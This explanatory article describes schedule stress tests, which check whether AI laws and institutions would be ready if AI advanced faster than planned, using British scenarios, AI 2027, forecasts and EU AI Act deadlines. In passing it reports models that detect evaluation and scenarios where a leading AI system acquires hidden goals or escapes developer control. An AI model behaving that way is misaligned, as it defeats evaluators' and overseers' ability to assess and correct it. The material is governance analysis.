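# Schedule stress tests for AI governance: how policies hold up if AI develops faster than expected

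## What is a schedule stress test?

A schedule stress test examines how a law, policy or institution would perform if artificial intelligence developed faster than policymakers expected. Suppose a government decides that inspectors must examine any AI model that can break into computer networks on its own before a company may release it. Officials allow twenty months: eight for parliament to pass the law, six for a regulator to write the technical standard, and six to hire and train the inspectors. They expect the first such model in thirty months, which leaves ten to spare. If it arrives in twelve months instead, the law will have passed, but the standard will still be two months from completion and the regulator will have no inspectors.

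The twenty months are the policy lead time, meaning the time from now until a measure works in practice, including decision, law-making, staffing and enforcement. The margin is the time until the capability arrives minus the lead time. In the officials' plan it was ten months (30 − 20). With the early arrival it is minus eight months (12 − 20), and a negative margin means the measure is late. The same calculation applies to real legislation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement.

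### The parts of a test

A schedule stress test needs an object, a timeline and a standard. The object is the policy or institution being tested, which can be a single clause, a whole statute, or a regulator with its staff and powers. If the object is as vague as "AI regulation", nobody can tell afterwards which part failed.

In this field, a timeline is an assumed set of dates by which AI systems reach stated levels of capability. The analyst starts from the baseline, which is the timeline the policy's drafters had in mind. Often they never wrote it down, and the analyst has to infer it from deadlines and review dates. The analyst then replaces the baseline with a compressed timeline, in which the same capabilities arrive earlier or closer together. Closer spacing is a separate problem because a regulator that can handle one new hazard a year may be in time for the first and still fail when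 three more follow within months.

The standard is the line between passing and failing, and it must be set before the test begins. The easiest standard is a margin of zero or better, but some rules could meet it and still be useless because they take effect on time but don't cover any models. This could happen to the AI rules that apply only above a threshold of training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model. Developers can now also improve a model's abilities by using more compute while it works on an answer, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this may weaken such thresholds.

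A fuller standard is therefore that, when the institution has to act, somebody has the authority, information and means to do so and is accountable for the decision. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) sets the standard that governance should stay usable whether progress slows, continues at roughly its current rate or accelerates substantially. The breakpoint is the first level of capability or compression at which a policy no longer yields a usable, accountable response. Poudyal (2026) applied the term to the rules of five Australian universities in *Stress-testing university AI governance*.

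### Frontier AI, AGI and takeoff

Frontier AI, a term that comes up in nearly every timeline, means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the systems it covers keep changing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many uses) trained with more than 10^26 operations. A schedule stress test suits this kind of provision because the threshold stays fixed while the most capable systems change.

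Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to deploy the machines. Both forecasts are old by the field's standards, but the 69-year gap between them shows how much the definition matters. "AGI by 2030" is therefore hardly a specific timeline to test a law against, and it is safer to name the task that the AI can do and the date.

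Takeoff is a period of rapidly accelerating capability, usually because AI does much of the research that improves AI. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the Centre for Future Generations, describes years of expected progress shrinking to months, fast enough to make a governance framework obsolete within months of its introduction. In a stress test, a takeoff shortens the wait for later capabilities more than for earlier ones, so a rule due next year might still arrive in time, while a rule due in five years would be late by most of those five years.

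### Policy stress-testing in government

*Stress Testing Governance* (Van Loo, 2022) traces stress testing, the idea of loading a structure until it fails, to sixteenth-century engineers who wanted to know whether a structure might break in a storm, an earthquake or a flood. Armies began to play war games in the mid-nineteenth century. The term "stress test" entered everyday politics with the financial crisis. US Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner announced a "comprehensive stress test" for banks in 2009, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required such tests every year for the largest institutions. Supervisors then began to use the tests more widely. *Using stress testing in the policy process* (Budnik, 2022) describes how the European Central Bank moved from checking single banks to checking whether its own policies suffice.

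Government foresight units, which help ministries think about the long term, run stress tests on policies. They call this policy stress-testing or wind-tunnelling, after the wind tunnels in which engineers test model aircraft. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), from the British Government Office for Science, defines it as testing policy options against a set of scenarios, trends or future events. A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future that planners use to test their plans, not a prediction.

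The office's exercise is designed for up to sixteen people and lasts about two hours. The facilitator introduces the scenarios, usually four, and then the policy options. Participants split into one group per scenario, imagine that their scenario is real, and judge whether each option is robust, redundant or in need of modification. They may not change the scenario to make an option work better. At the end, everyone fills in a grid with policies down the side and scenarios across the top, and discusses what it implies. "Redundant" is ambiguous, since it could mean that a policy fails or that nobody needs it any more. *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024), the office's blank form for the exercise, uses the clearer phrase "will not work".

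The Government Office for Science calls a single workshop "rough and ready" and expects a complex policy to need several rounds. The method's weak point is its participants, who are often the policy's owners. The office warns facilitators about groupthink and defensiveness, and New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet lists confirmation bias as a limitation of the method.

The European Parliament has a more laborious procedure for legislation. Fernandes and Heflich (2022), in *How to stress-test EU policies*, describe it as a critical assessment of how well a law is prepared for disruptive events, such as how EU rules on legal migration would hold up if the internet failed. The research behind their study, *Stress-testing EU policies* by Andersen, Lunkeit and colleagues, included a trial on the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal. The team rated a list of unlikely but damaging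 events and chose a large-scale cyber-attack and a flood that submerges much of the world. They mapped the consequences of each, then checked which provisions of the draft those consequences would undermine.

The cyber-attack exposed a gap in the draft, which relied on logs, technical documentation and registers to keep high-risk AI systems under control but had no provision for losing all these records at once. Its procedure for dangerous systems worked case by case. Andersen and colleagues suggested storing the records off-grid.

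Neither event concerned the speed of AI. The team did note that the European Commission would first report on the Act five years after its entry into force and every four years after that, and they counted this review clause among the features that would help the law adapt. A schedule stress test would have treated the same clause as a likely weakness, because five years is a long time to wait if the technology changes within a year. The European Parliamentary Research Service later used the method on rail transport policy.

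### How it differs from its neighbours

Forecasters estimate when an AI capability will arrive, whereas a schedule stress test assumes a date and examines what would happen to a policy if the capability arrived then. A test might show that if a model arrives in twelve months, the inspectors will be eight months late, and this result holds whether the chance of that arrival date is 5 per cent or 50. Forecasts and stress tests are still complementary, since a government with a limited budget will want to know how likely a scenario is before paying to fix the policy. Sarma and colleagues would have planners spend less effort on the date of AGI and more on preparing for a range of futures, much as defence planners prepare for a war without first agreeing how likely it is. Van Loo uses a comparison from cardiology, in which risk modelling is like analysing a patient's blood and a stress test is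 like putting the patient on a treadmill and turning up the speed.

Scenario planning is more similar to a stress test, but it explores what could happen and may not test any policy. Its scenarios are often used in stress tests, as with the British government's scenarios for AI in 2030 or the five in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, which range from a new AI winter (a long slump in progress and funding) to an intelligence explosion. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, by the AI Futures Project, makes a similar distinction. It uses "scenario planning" for exploring possibilities and "scenario scrutiny" for checking and strengthening a particular plan.

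Safety testing of AI models has a confusingly similar name, but it examines the AI system rather than the institutions that govern it. Developers and outside evaluators measure what a model can do or tends to do, often with benchmarks, which are standardised sets of tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls such evaluations almost ubiquitous, though of greatly varying rigour, and reports that some models notice when they are being evaluated, which makes the results unreliable. An evaluator may establish that a new model can break into networks, but benchmarks don't measure whether any authority is ready to receive that result and act on it.

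### Strict and loose tests

A strict schedule stress test varies the speed of AI progress and holds everything else fixed. It is a form of what foresight practitioners call sensitivity analysis, the study of how changes in individual outside factors affect a policy's performance. Applied to the invented inspection law, with its lead time of twenty months, it looks like this:

| Speed of progress, compared with the plan | Capability arrives after | Margin |
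|---|---|---|
| As planned | 30 months | +10 months |
| 1.5 times | 20 months | 0 |
| 2 times | 15 months | −5 months |
| 2.5 times | 12 months | −8 months |

The law holds up if AI develops up to one and a half times as fast as expected, but fails if it develops twice as fast. Only the speed changed in the table, so speed alone explains the failure. For the law to hold up at double speed, the government must cut five months from its schedule.

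In a loose test, people imagine a policy, or themselves, in a single fast scenario and consider what would happen. The AI Futures Project does this with legal liability for AI developers. In its scenario, set in 2027, an American company is using an AI system to speed up its own research fiftyfold without knowing whether the system shares its goals, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. If the company continues, it may lose control of the system, and if it stops, it gives up its lead. The group argues that a liability law does nothing to settle that choice. That may be right, but the scenario combines great speed with a race between countries and an untrustworthy AI system, and any of the three could be the reason the law fails. Liability might still fail if the same events took ten years. The group accepts that a reader concerned about other dangers, such as criminal misuse of AI, could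 reasonably disagree, and it says that fixating on one scenario is perhaps the biggest risk of the practice.

Most published exercises are loose, partly because a vivid story is easier to produce than a controlled comparison and holds the attention of busy officials. A better reason is that in the real world speed would not change alone. A government that saw a crisis coming might pass a law in three weeks instead of the eight months it had expected, or its officials might use AI to draft the technical standard. A strict test leaves out such changes to isolate the effect of speed. Loose tests are good at revealing unforeseen failures but poor at showing that speed caused them.

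### Three families of method

The simplest stress tests are done on paper. An analyst reads a law or an institution's rules, compares the deadlines and powers in them with the assumed dates of AI advances, and records where the response would fail. Strict tests are easiest to run this way, but in practice the institution may depart considerably from its written rules.

Comparison across scenarios tests several policies against several futures, including slow ones. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends a demanding form called robust decision making, in which analysts test candidate strategies in hundreds of plausible futures to find where each is vulnerable. A robust policy performs acceptably across many scenarios, though it may not be the best policy in any of them. A timeline-contingent policy makes sense only if AI arrives within a certain period. For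 example, a ten-year programme to train inspectors helps little if they are needed in two years. Planners can hold such a policy in reserve with a trigger, an observable event agreed in advance that sets off a stated action. Sarma and colleagues propose two events that should make planners revise their assumptions about a slow timeline: AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI taking over more than half of AI research.

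The remaining family is games. In a tabletop exercise, participants take roles (a minister, the head of an AI company, a foreign government) and respond to an unfolding scenario in a facilitated discussion or game. The organisers then write an after-action report on what participants did and what was learned. Some games cover years of AI development in an afternoon, while others, including RAND's, present a single crisis. Van Loo expects role-play to achieve something that written analysis cannot, because people tend to neglect dangers they have never experienced, and a simulation gives them a kind of experience.

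What a game tests depends on its design. *Testing AI Governance Before Deployment* (2026), by the organisers of a July 2026 session at the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, argues that tabletop exercises rehearse who responds and how fast but leave the treaty or regulation itself untested. It also says that no equivalent method exists for testing rules, but governments have wind-tunnelled policies for years. The criticism of tabletop exercises is fair for many games, though. If the players never have to check what the statute lets them do, the people running the game learn about the players but very little about the law.

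## How fast a timeline should a test assume?

Any method requires choosing a timeline first, and "AI arrives early" is too vague to test a policy against. The timeline needs to specify at least four things. The first is the arrival date, when a system with the capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. The second is the speed of improvement after arrival, which determines how soon a better system replaces it. The third is warning time, the period between officials learning that the capability is coming and its arrival. The fourth is the delay before wide use, while businesses, public services and criminals adopt the technology.

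Suppose a government is preparing for AI that can do the work of a junior accountant. The table compresses one setting at a time and leaves the other three as planned.

| Setting | Planners expect | Compressed to | Who struggles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival date | 2031 | 2028 | Parliament, which has scheduled the new audit law for 2030 |
| Speed of improvement | A major advance every year | Every two months | The audit regulator, which needs six months to approve a model |
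| Warning time | Two years | Two months | Ministers, who must manage with the powers and money they already have |
| Delay before wide use | Eight years | One year | Job centres and colleges, which receive the redundant accountants all at once |

The margin defined earlier depends only on the arrival date, which works if the government starts today. But governments often wait until something convinces them to act, and then the warning time matters more. The hypothetical inspection law takes twenty months. If officials start only when they get a warning, and it comes six months before the model does, the law will be fourteen months late whether the model arrives in 2027 or 2037.

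The RAND review of AGI forecasting supports keeping the settings apart. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably changes the economy or national security. AI researchers usually forecast the first and economists the last, so "AGI by 2030" and "no major effect on jobs until 2045" could both be right. Past technologies are little help in estimating the delay in between. American factories took two to four decades to turn electricity into productivity gains across whole sectors, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months.

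How quickly AI would improve after reaching human level is just as uncertain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the step from human-level AI to superintelligence (AI far better than people at virtually everything) fast if it took minutes to days and slow if it took decades or longer. Some researchers expect shortages of data, hardware or ideas to stretch this step over a decade or more, even after AI can do all AI research. Others expect it to begin inside a company's laboratory before customers have the product, which would leave governments with very little warning. Sarma and colleagues consider annual assessments too slow for that case, and note that four companies released major new models within 25 days in late 2025.

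### The British scenarios for 2030

The British government has made these choices twice. For the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, the Government Office for Science consulted more than 70 experts and picked five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 possible combinations. The office removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the final five. Its report, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), is dated January 2024, but the office did not publish it until April 2025, about seventeen months after the summit. It warns that parts of it might soon go out of date.

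The replacement, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), came out in June 2026. The office wrote it with the AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, and the technology ministry. It rests on six uncertainties:

- capability, meaning how fast AI improves and in which fields it matches people;
- distribution, meaning how many companies and countries have the best systems and who can afford them;
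- security, meaning whether AI stays under control and how well criminals and hostile states exploit it;
- adoption, meaning how widely people use AI and how much they let it do alone;
- labour displacement, which the first set had counted as part of adoption;
- global cooperation.

Each is scored from 1 to 5, where 1 and 5 are the plausible extremes for 2030. A capability score of 1 still means systems substantially better than those of 2026. The five scenarios score as follows.

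| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows after 2028. Slow Burn is fairly quiet. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download nearly catch up with the best, and attackers generally outpace defenders. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, the present trend continues until AI can do most of what a remote worker does. Workers mostly keep their jobs and supervise AI in Augmented Growth, but in Transformation Economy unemployment reaches the level of a recession and much of the profit goes abroad.

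In Take-Off, the fast case, the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, because AI has taken over AI research. A partnership between the American government and American companies controls these systems. Britain and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance get limited access several months after the American government, and the public gets access several months after that. China is close behind. The leading system has picked up hidden goals in training, and the people racing to deploy it dismiss the signs. On the four settings, Take-Off has a date of 2029, very rapid improvement, a short delay before wide use, and a short warning for Britain, because a foreign partnership has the system first.

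The office doesn't estimate how likely its scenarios are. It also leaves out anything the British government might do, so that a department can add its own policy to a scenario and see what changes. In the first set of scenarios, the office called this approach "policy off" and acknowledged that a government was unlikely to do nothing until 2030.

The scenarios have two weaknesses as a test of schedules. First, all of them describe the world of 2030, so they differ more in how advanced AI is than in when it became so. None has its decisive systems before 2029, so a department whose new rules take effect in 2028 would never be late. Second, the scenarios don't isolate speed. All six scores change between Slow Burn and Take-Off. The closest to a controlled comparison is Transformation Economy against Take-Off, where cooperation stays the same and three other scores change by one point, but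 security drops from 4 to 1. If a policy works in Transformation Economy and fails in Take-Off, the cause could be more capable AI or disobedient AI. The office also sets out the three capability trajectories (slowed, continued, taken off) separately from the stories, and these suit a strict test better.

The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios to its own field. It assumed AI would be highly capable, reasoning that the question for a health service is how it will deploy advanced AI, and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. Its staff extended each scenario further into the future and checked them in interviews with clinicians, regulators, academics and AI companies. Assuming high capability is sensible for an organisation that mostly buys technology. But the department can no longer tell whether a weakness comes from fast AI or would exist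 anyway, because it dropped both slow scenarios.

### *AI 2027* and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a much faster schedule in a scenario about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In mid-2025, the scenario has clumsy AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. By early 2026, AI is helping OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50 per cent faster than its staff could alone, and by January 2027, three times as fast. During 2027, the systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks.

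The scenario presents that last step as roughly a median guess and describes it as plausibly going up to five times faster or slower, so a year could become anything from ten weeks to five years. An institution that needs twenty months to act would be far too late at the fast end of that range but have ample time at the slow end. Up to the end of 2026, the scenario mostly extends existing trends in computing power and test scores. After that, AI speeds up AI research in the story, and the scenario presents its dates as much less firm.

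Co-author Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of an interview podcast, that the 2027 timeline was similar to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the time they published, their medians were later and 2027 was only the most likely single year, which they clarified in a note added in November 2025. The distinction matters because such forecasts have long tails, which can put the median years after the most likely year. In 2026 Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task was 2028, but he gave it only a 27 per cent chance of arriving by then, according to Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. His median was 2030.

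The same people have since moved their dates earlier again. They track a milestone called the automated coder, reached when a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, reports that in three months Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had performed better than the two forecasters had expected. Kokotajlo had also reduced the length of the tasks he thought AI would have to complete reliably, from three years to one.

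In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65 per cent as fast as the AI 2027 scenario had predicted. At that rate, the final step would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. In August, the AI Futures Project raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent and moved its forecasts slightly earlier.

The scenario was less accurate on politics. In it, China nationalises its AI research in mid-2026, which the group accepts has not happened. Public attention to AI has also not grown as predicted, according to the survey the group had chosen to measure it. These misses matter to anyone who borrows the schedule to test institutions, because such a test is about how governments and publics react. The group now also assumes in its forecasts that nobody slows AI down, by regulation or otherwise. A stress test needs that assumption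 for the same reason that the British scenarios leave out British policy, but it makes the dates earlier than they would be in a plain prediction.

### The evidence on dates

Forecasts have moved earlier under every method Sarma and colleagues reviewed. The median answer in large surveys of AI researchers went from 2060 to 2047 in one year. On Metaculus, a website where thousands of people forecast events, the median for AGI fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Central estimates still differ by almost a century, depending on who is asked and what they are asked.

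| Forecaster | What has to exist | Central date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | AI Futures Project |
| Lifland | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | AI Futures Project |
| Kokotajlo | AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | Forethought |
| Metaculus users | AGI by the site's own criteria | About 2033 | Sarma and colleagues |
| The author of *Broad Timelines* | AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 | Forethought |
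| Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | 2045 | Forethought |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | Machines that outperform people at every task | 2047 | Sarma and colleagues |
| The same researchers | Full automation of labour | 2116 | Sarma and colleagues |

Definitions account for part of the spread. In exercises that RAND ran in 2024, players' recommendations varied greatly with the definition of AGI they had in mind and the time they thought they had. Even under a single definition, rewording the question moves the median by ten to fifteen years. Sarma and colleagues also point out that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

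No forecast of AGI has yet come due, so none of these forecasters has a track record on it and nobody knows which to trust. Surveyed experts have tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they were asked, although the evidence for this pattern is thin. Forecasting sites tend to give earlier dates because they need criteria that can be checked, and these are usually easier to meet than the broader idea of AGI. Nobody has systematically and independently replicated the best-known models that derive a date from growth in computing power. Some heads of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years as of early 2026, but they are also raising money on that expectation. The RAND review is a limited guide to these forecasts because it is not a systematic review, and language models drafted most of its text, which the researchers then checked.

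Measurements of present systems are firmer. METR, an American organisation that tests what AI can do without help, times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time. This length grew from about four minutes in March 2024 to twelve hours in February 2026, according to the Government Office for Science. That is a doubling roughly every three months. At the average rate between 2019 and 2025, a doubling every seven months, it would have reached only about forty minutes.

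A designer can extend the trend, but the result depends heavily on the doubling time. Starting from twelve hours in February 2026, AI would reach tasks that take a person a working month (about 167 hours) in spring 2028 if task length doubles every seven months, or in spring 2027 if it doubles every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated in April. The British scenarios include month-long tasks in their middle case for 2030, which assumes the trend continues, so that case could turn out to be slow on this measure.

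The trend covers only software tasks with clear right answers, and it is based on a 50 per cent success rate, which would be too low for an office assistant. The Government Office for Science warns that the figures do not show that AI can work as independently on messier tasks. The AI Futures Project based its earlier model on METR's data but now gives them less weight, because it doubts that any particular task length would mean that coding is fully automated.

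Its preferred method starts from an estimate of how much AI already speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. The simplest version subtracts 1 from the speed-up, because a speed-up of 1 means no change, and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 for the automated coder. The remainder must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to May 2028. But METR's own study of developers found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thinks this is too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part, and Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest possible value. Starting from 1.04 moves the result to spring 2030, about two years later, and outsiders can barely observe the present speed-up.

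Methods based on task length, speed-up and company revenue gave similar dates, which the group found encouraging. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The group acknowledges that it may have favoured its existing views without noticing.

More recent opinion has moved in the same direction. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), published on 19 November by the American news site Defense One, reported that some experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as early as 2027 because AI was speeding up research. This doesn't show that 2027 is likely, but a test whose fastest case begins in 2029 leaves out dates that some experts now consider possible.

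### One fast case or a wide spread of dates?

The case for concentrating a test on early arrival is that institutions are least ready for it and nobody can wait for the evidence to settle. Forethought argues against fixing on any single date but accepts both points. Its essay recommends that governments give early arrival more weight than its probability alone would justify. It compares a minister who ignores early arrival to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as before.

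The disagreement starts with the next premise, that whatever works in the fast case will also work in slower ones. Sarma and colleagues believe this is often true, and it probably is for general-purpose tools such as emergency powers or a competent testing team. Forethought gives a good reason to doubt it. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the American president, the leading companies and the main technologies will probably be the ones we have now. If it arrives in 2035, a crash may have removed some of those companies, and China may have responded to American export controls by building a strong chip industry. A law written around three American companies could pass every test that assumes 2028 and still target the wrong companies in 2035.

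Kokotajlo's forecast puts a 28 per cent chance on the present American presidential term, 35 per cent on the next, 13 per cent on the one after and 24 per cent on everything later. A plan made only for the most likely term therefore ignores almost two-thirds of the probability. Planning around an early date also makes slow projects look less worthwhile than they are. *Broad Timelines* gives the example of a book that needs five years to have any influence. The paper puts the chance that transformative AI comes first at one in five, so the book keeps 80 per cent of its expected value. By the same reasoning, a ten-year programme for training AI inspectors would keep more than half its value on the paper's median of 2038, but only about a quarter on Kokotajlo's forecast, though the two forecasts are for somewhat different events.

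This argument is strong for budget decisions but weaker for deciding what to test. A training programme commits money for years, while checking a law against one more date takes an analyst a few days. The fast case is therefore worth testing even for someone who thinks it unlikely.

The last premise is that a missed date damages credibility. Forethought expects some of this damage when 2027 ends, because many media outlets reported *AI 2027* as a sharp prediction when it was meant as an illustration. *AI 2027* is partly to blame, because its introduction called the scenario its authors' "best guess" and named predictive accuracy as the goal, and the clarifying note came seven months later. Its authors may not be embarrassed when the year ends, given the pace they measured in August. Still, the risk is real for a public body, which may need ministers to listen to it again.

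Refusing to name likelihoods carries a different risk. Forethought fears that many ministers will pick the date that suits them if told that experts' estimates vary widely. The British scenarios allow this, although the only department whose choice is on record discarded the slow scenarios and kept the fast one. It is better to test the earliest date that informed people take seriously, then at least one much later date with different companies and governments involved. Spending on each should be based on a forecast that covers the whole range.

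### What the designer should state

A reader can judge a test only if its designer states the baseline, the compression, the definition and the reason for choosing them. Published exercises tend to omit at least one of these. The British scenarios define their capabilities in detail and explain that they aim to stretch departments' assumptions, but they can't state a baseline because every department has its own. *AI 2027* gives dates and definitions, but its reason for choosing 2027 became clear only afterwards.

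According to the timetable attached to the bill, the inspection law's drafters expected a model that can break into networks on its own to arrive in thirty months. A model meets this description if it succeeds in at least half its attempts on a named set of practice networks without human help. The test assumes that such a model arrives in twelve months, with six months' warning, and keeps the drafters' assumptions about the speed of later improvement and the delay before wide use. The test's designer chose twelve months because it is the earliest date in the forecasts the government consulted, and puts the chance of arrival by then at one in ten.

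## Can a rule take effect before the AI it is meant to govern?

The hypothetical inspection law takes twenty months because its stages run one after another: eight months in parliament, six for the technical standard, and six to hire inspectors. In practice, a government also needs time to notice the problem and decide to act before these stages, and to enforce the rules after them. To be ready sooner, it can shorten a stage or run several at once.

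### From noticing to enforcing

A capability may exist for some time before a test reveals it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this delay mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They put all dangers on one scale from 0 to 10 and give the tests a sensitivity at each level, which is roughly the rate at which they detect abilities of that severity. The evaluators' estimate of an AI model's danger is the highest level that any test has detected, so it can be too low but never too high. If the AI model has passed the danger threshold, the chance that the evaluators have missed this is e^−S, where S is the sensitivity added up over all the levels between the threshold and the AI model's true level.

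In their example, the threshold is at level 5 and AI gains one level per time step. With a sensitivity of 0.5 at every level, S reaches 2.5 (5 × 0.5) when AI is at level 10, and the chance that evaluators miss the threshold altogether is about 8 per cent. Those who notice it are 1.5 steps late on average, or 0.5 steps late if their tests are four times as sensitive. If evaluators have only weak tests above level 6, with a sensitivity of 0.1, S falls to 0.9 and the chance of missing the threshold rises to about 41 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but faster progress could produce such a gap in testing because it leaves evaluators less time to build tests for the next level.

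A government that waits for a positive test before starting work on a law adds the detection delay to its lead time. If detection took three months, the inspection law would be twenty-three months late.

New York has tried to shorten this stage. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to send a state office, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The office could therefore learn of a danger before the public has access to the model, provided the developer has looked for that danger.

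Officials can't decide on a problem before they notice it, and nobody can enforce a law that parliament hasn't passed, but the work in between can overlap, which shortens the lead time without anyone working faster. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025), the European Commission set up its AI Office, which supervises the most advanced models, by a decision of 24 January 2024. The AI Act entered into force six months later. If the government in the hypothetical case writes its standard and hires its inspectors at the same time, the lead time falls from twenty months to fourteen. If it starts both while parliament is still debating, and allows two months after the vote to bring the standard into line with the final text, the lead time falls to ten months.

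A regulator that hires staff before a law passes risks the law changing or failing. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a strict bill on frontier AI, but the governor vetoed it. A regulator that had already hired for it would have had staff but no powers.

When tasks overlap, the slowest one also determines the date for all the others. The AI Act originally gave standards bodies and national governments two years from its entry into force to prepare for most of the duties on high-risk AI systems. Both fell behind, so the EU postponed the duties in July 2026, according to its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

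### How much acceleration can a rule tolerate?

Let T be the number of months until the capability arrives on the baseline timeline, and L the policy lead time in months. The compression factor, k, is the speed of progress compared with the baseline, so k = 2 means that AI develops twice as fast as planned. Then:

margin = T/k − L

The rule is on time as long as the acceleration, k, is at most T/L. For the inspection law, this limit is 30/20, or 1.5. Writing the standard and hiring the inspectors at the same time raises it to 30/14, about 2.1, and starting both during the parliamentary debate raises it to 3.

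The formula assumes that progress speeds up evenly over the whole period and that officials don't respond by hurrying. If T is longer than L and preparations stay on schedule, T/L rises over time because each passing month shortens both by a month, but a postponement lowers the ratio.

The AI Act's high-risk duties illustrate the calculation. They cover AI systems that companies or authorities use for sensitive purposes such as recruitment, and AI systems built into regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second. Counting from December 2026, L is about 12 months for the first group and 20 for the second. If the capability is AI that outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and it arrives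 in January 2029, T is about 25 months. That date is an assumption, not a forecast, and its year comes from the British Take-Off scenario.

A duty may apply for some time before a regulator first enforces it, so the table also shows each lead time with six months added.

| High-risk duties | L | Greatest k tolerated | Margin at k = 1 | Margin at k = 1.5 | Margin at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
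| Sensitive uses, duties apply | 12 | 2.1 | +13 | +4.7 | +0.5 |
| Sensitive uses, first enforcement | 18 | 1.4 | +7 | −1.3 | −5.5 |
| Regulated products, duties apply | 20 | 1.25 | +5 | −3.3 | −7.5 |
| Regulated products, first enforcement | 26 | 0.96 | −1 | −9.3 | −13.5 |

The duties for sensitive uses would still legally apply just in time if AI develops twice as fast as assumed. With time for enforcement included, they are late at one and a half times the assumed speed, and the product duties are a month late even if nothing speeds up. Allowing six months for enforcement may be optimistic. When a national authority asks the AI Office to act against a system that only the Office supervises, the Office has up to four months just to say whether it will.

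But the high-risk duties hardly address the capability in the example. They depend on what an AI system is for, and most of the risks they target, such as bias, inaccuracy and weak security, are present in much less capable systems. A model that outperforms every expert isn't high-risk in this sense until somebody puts it to one of the listed uses or builds it into a regulated product. The duties don't apply at all while its developer uses it for AI research, so they would do little about that use even if they took effect five years early.

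Another chapter of the same Act comes much closer to taking effect before the AI it governs. It covers general-purpose models and puts extra duties on developers of the most advanced ones, which are those trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). These developers must notify the Commission of such models and assess and reduce the large-scale risks they pose. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, request access to a model for testing, or have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

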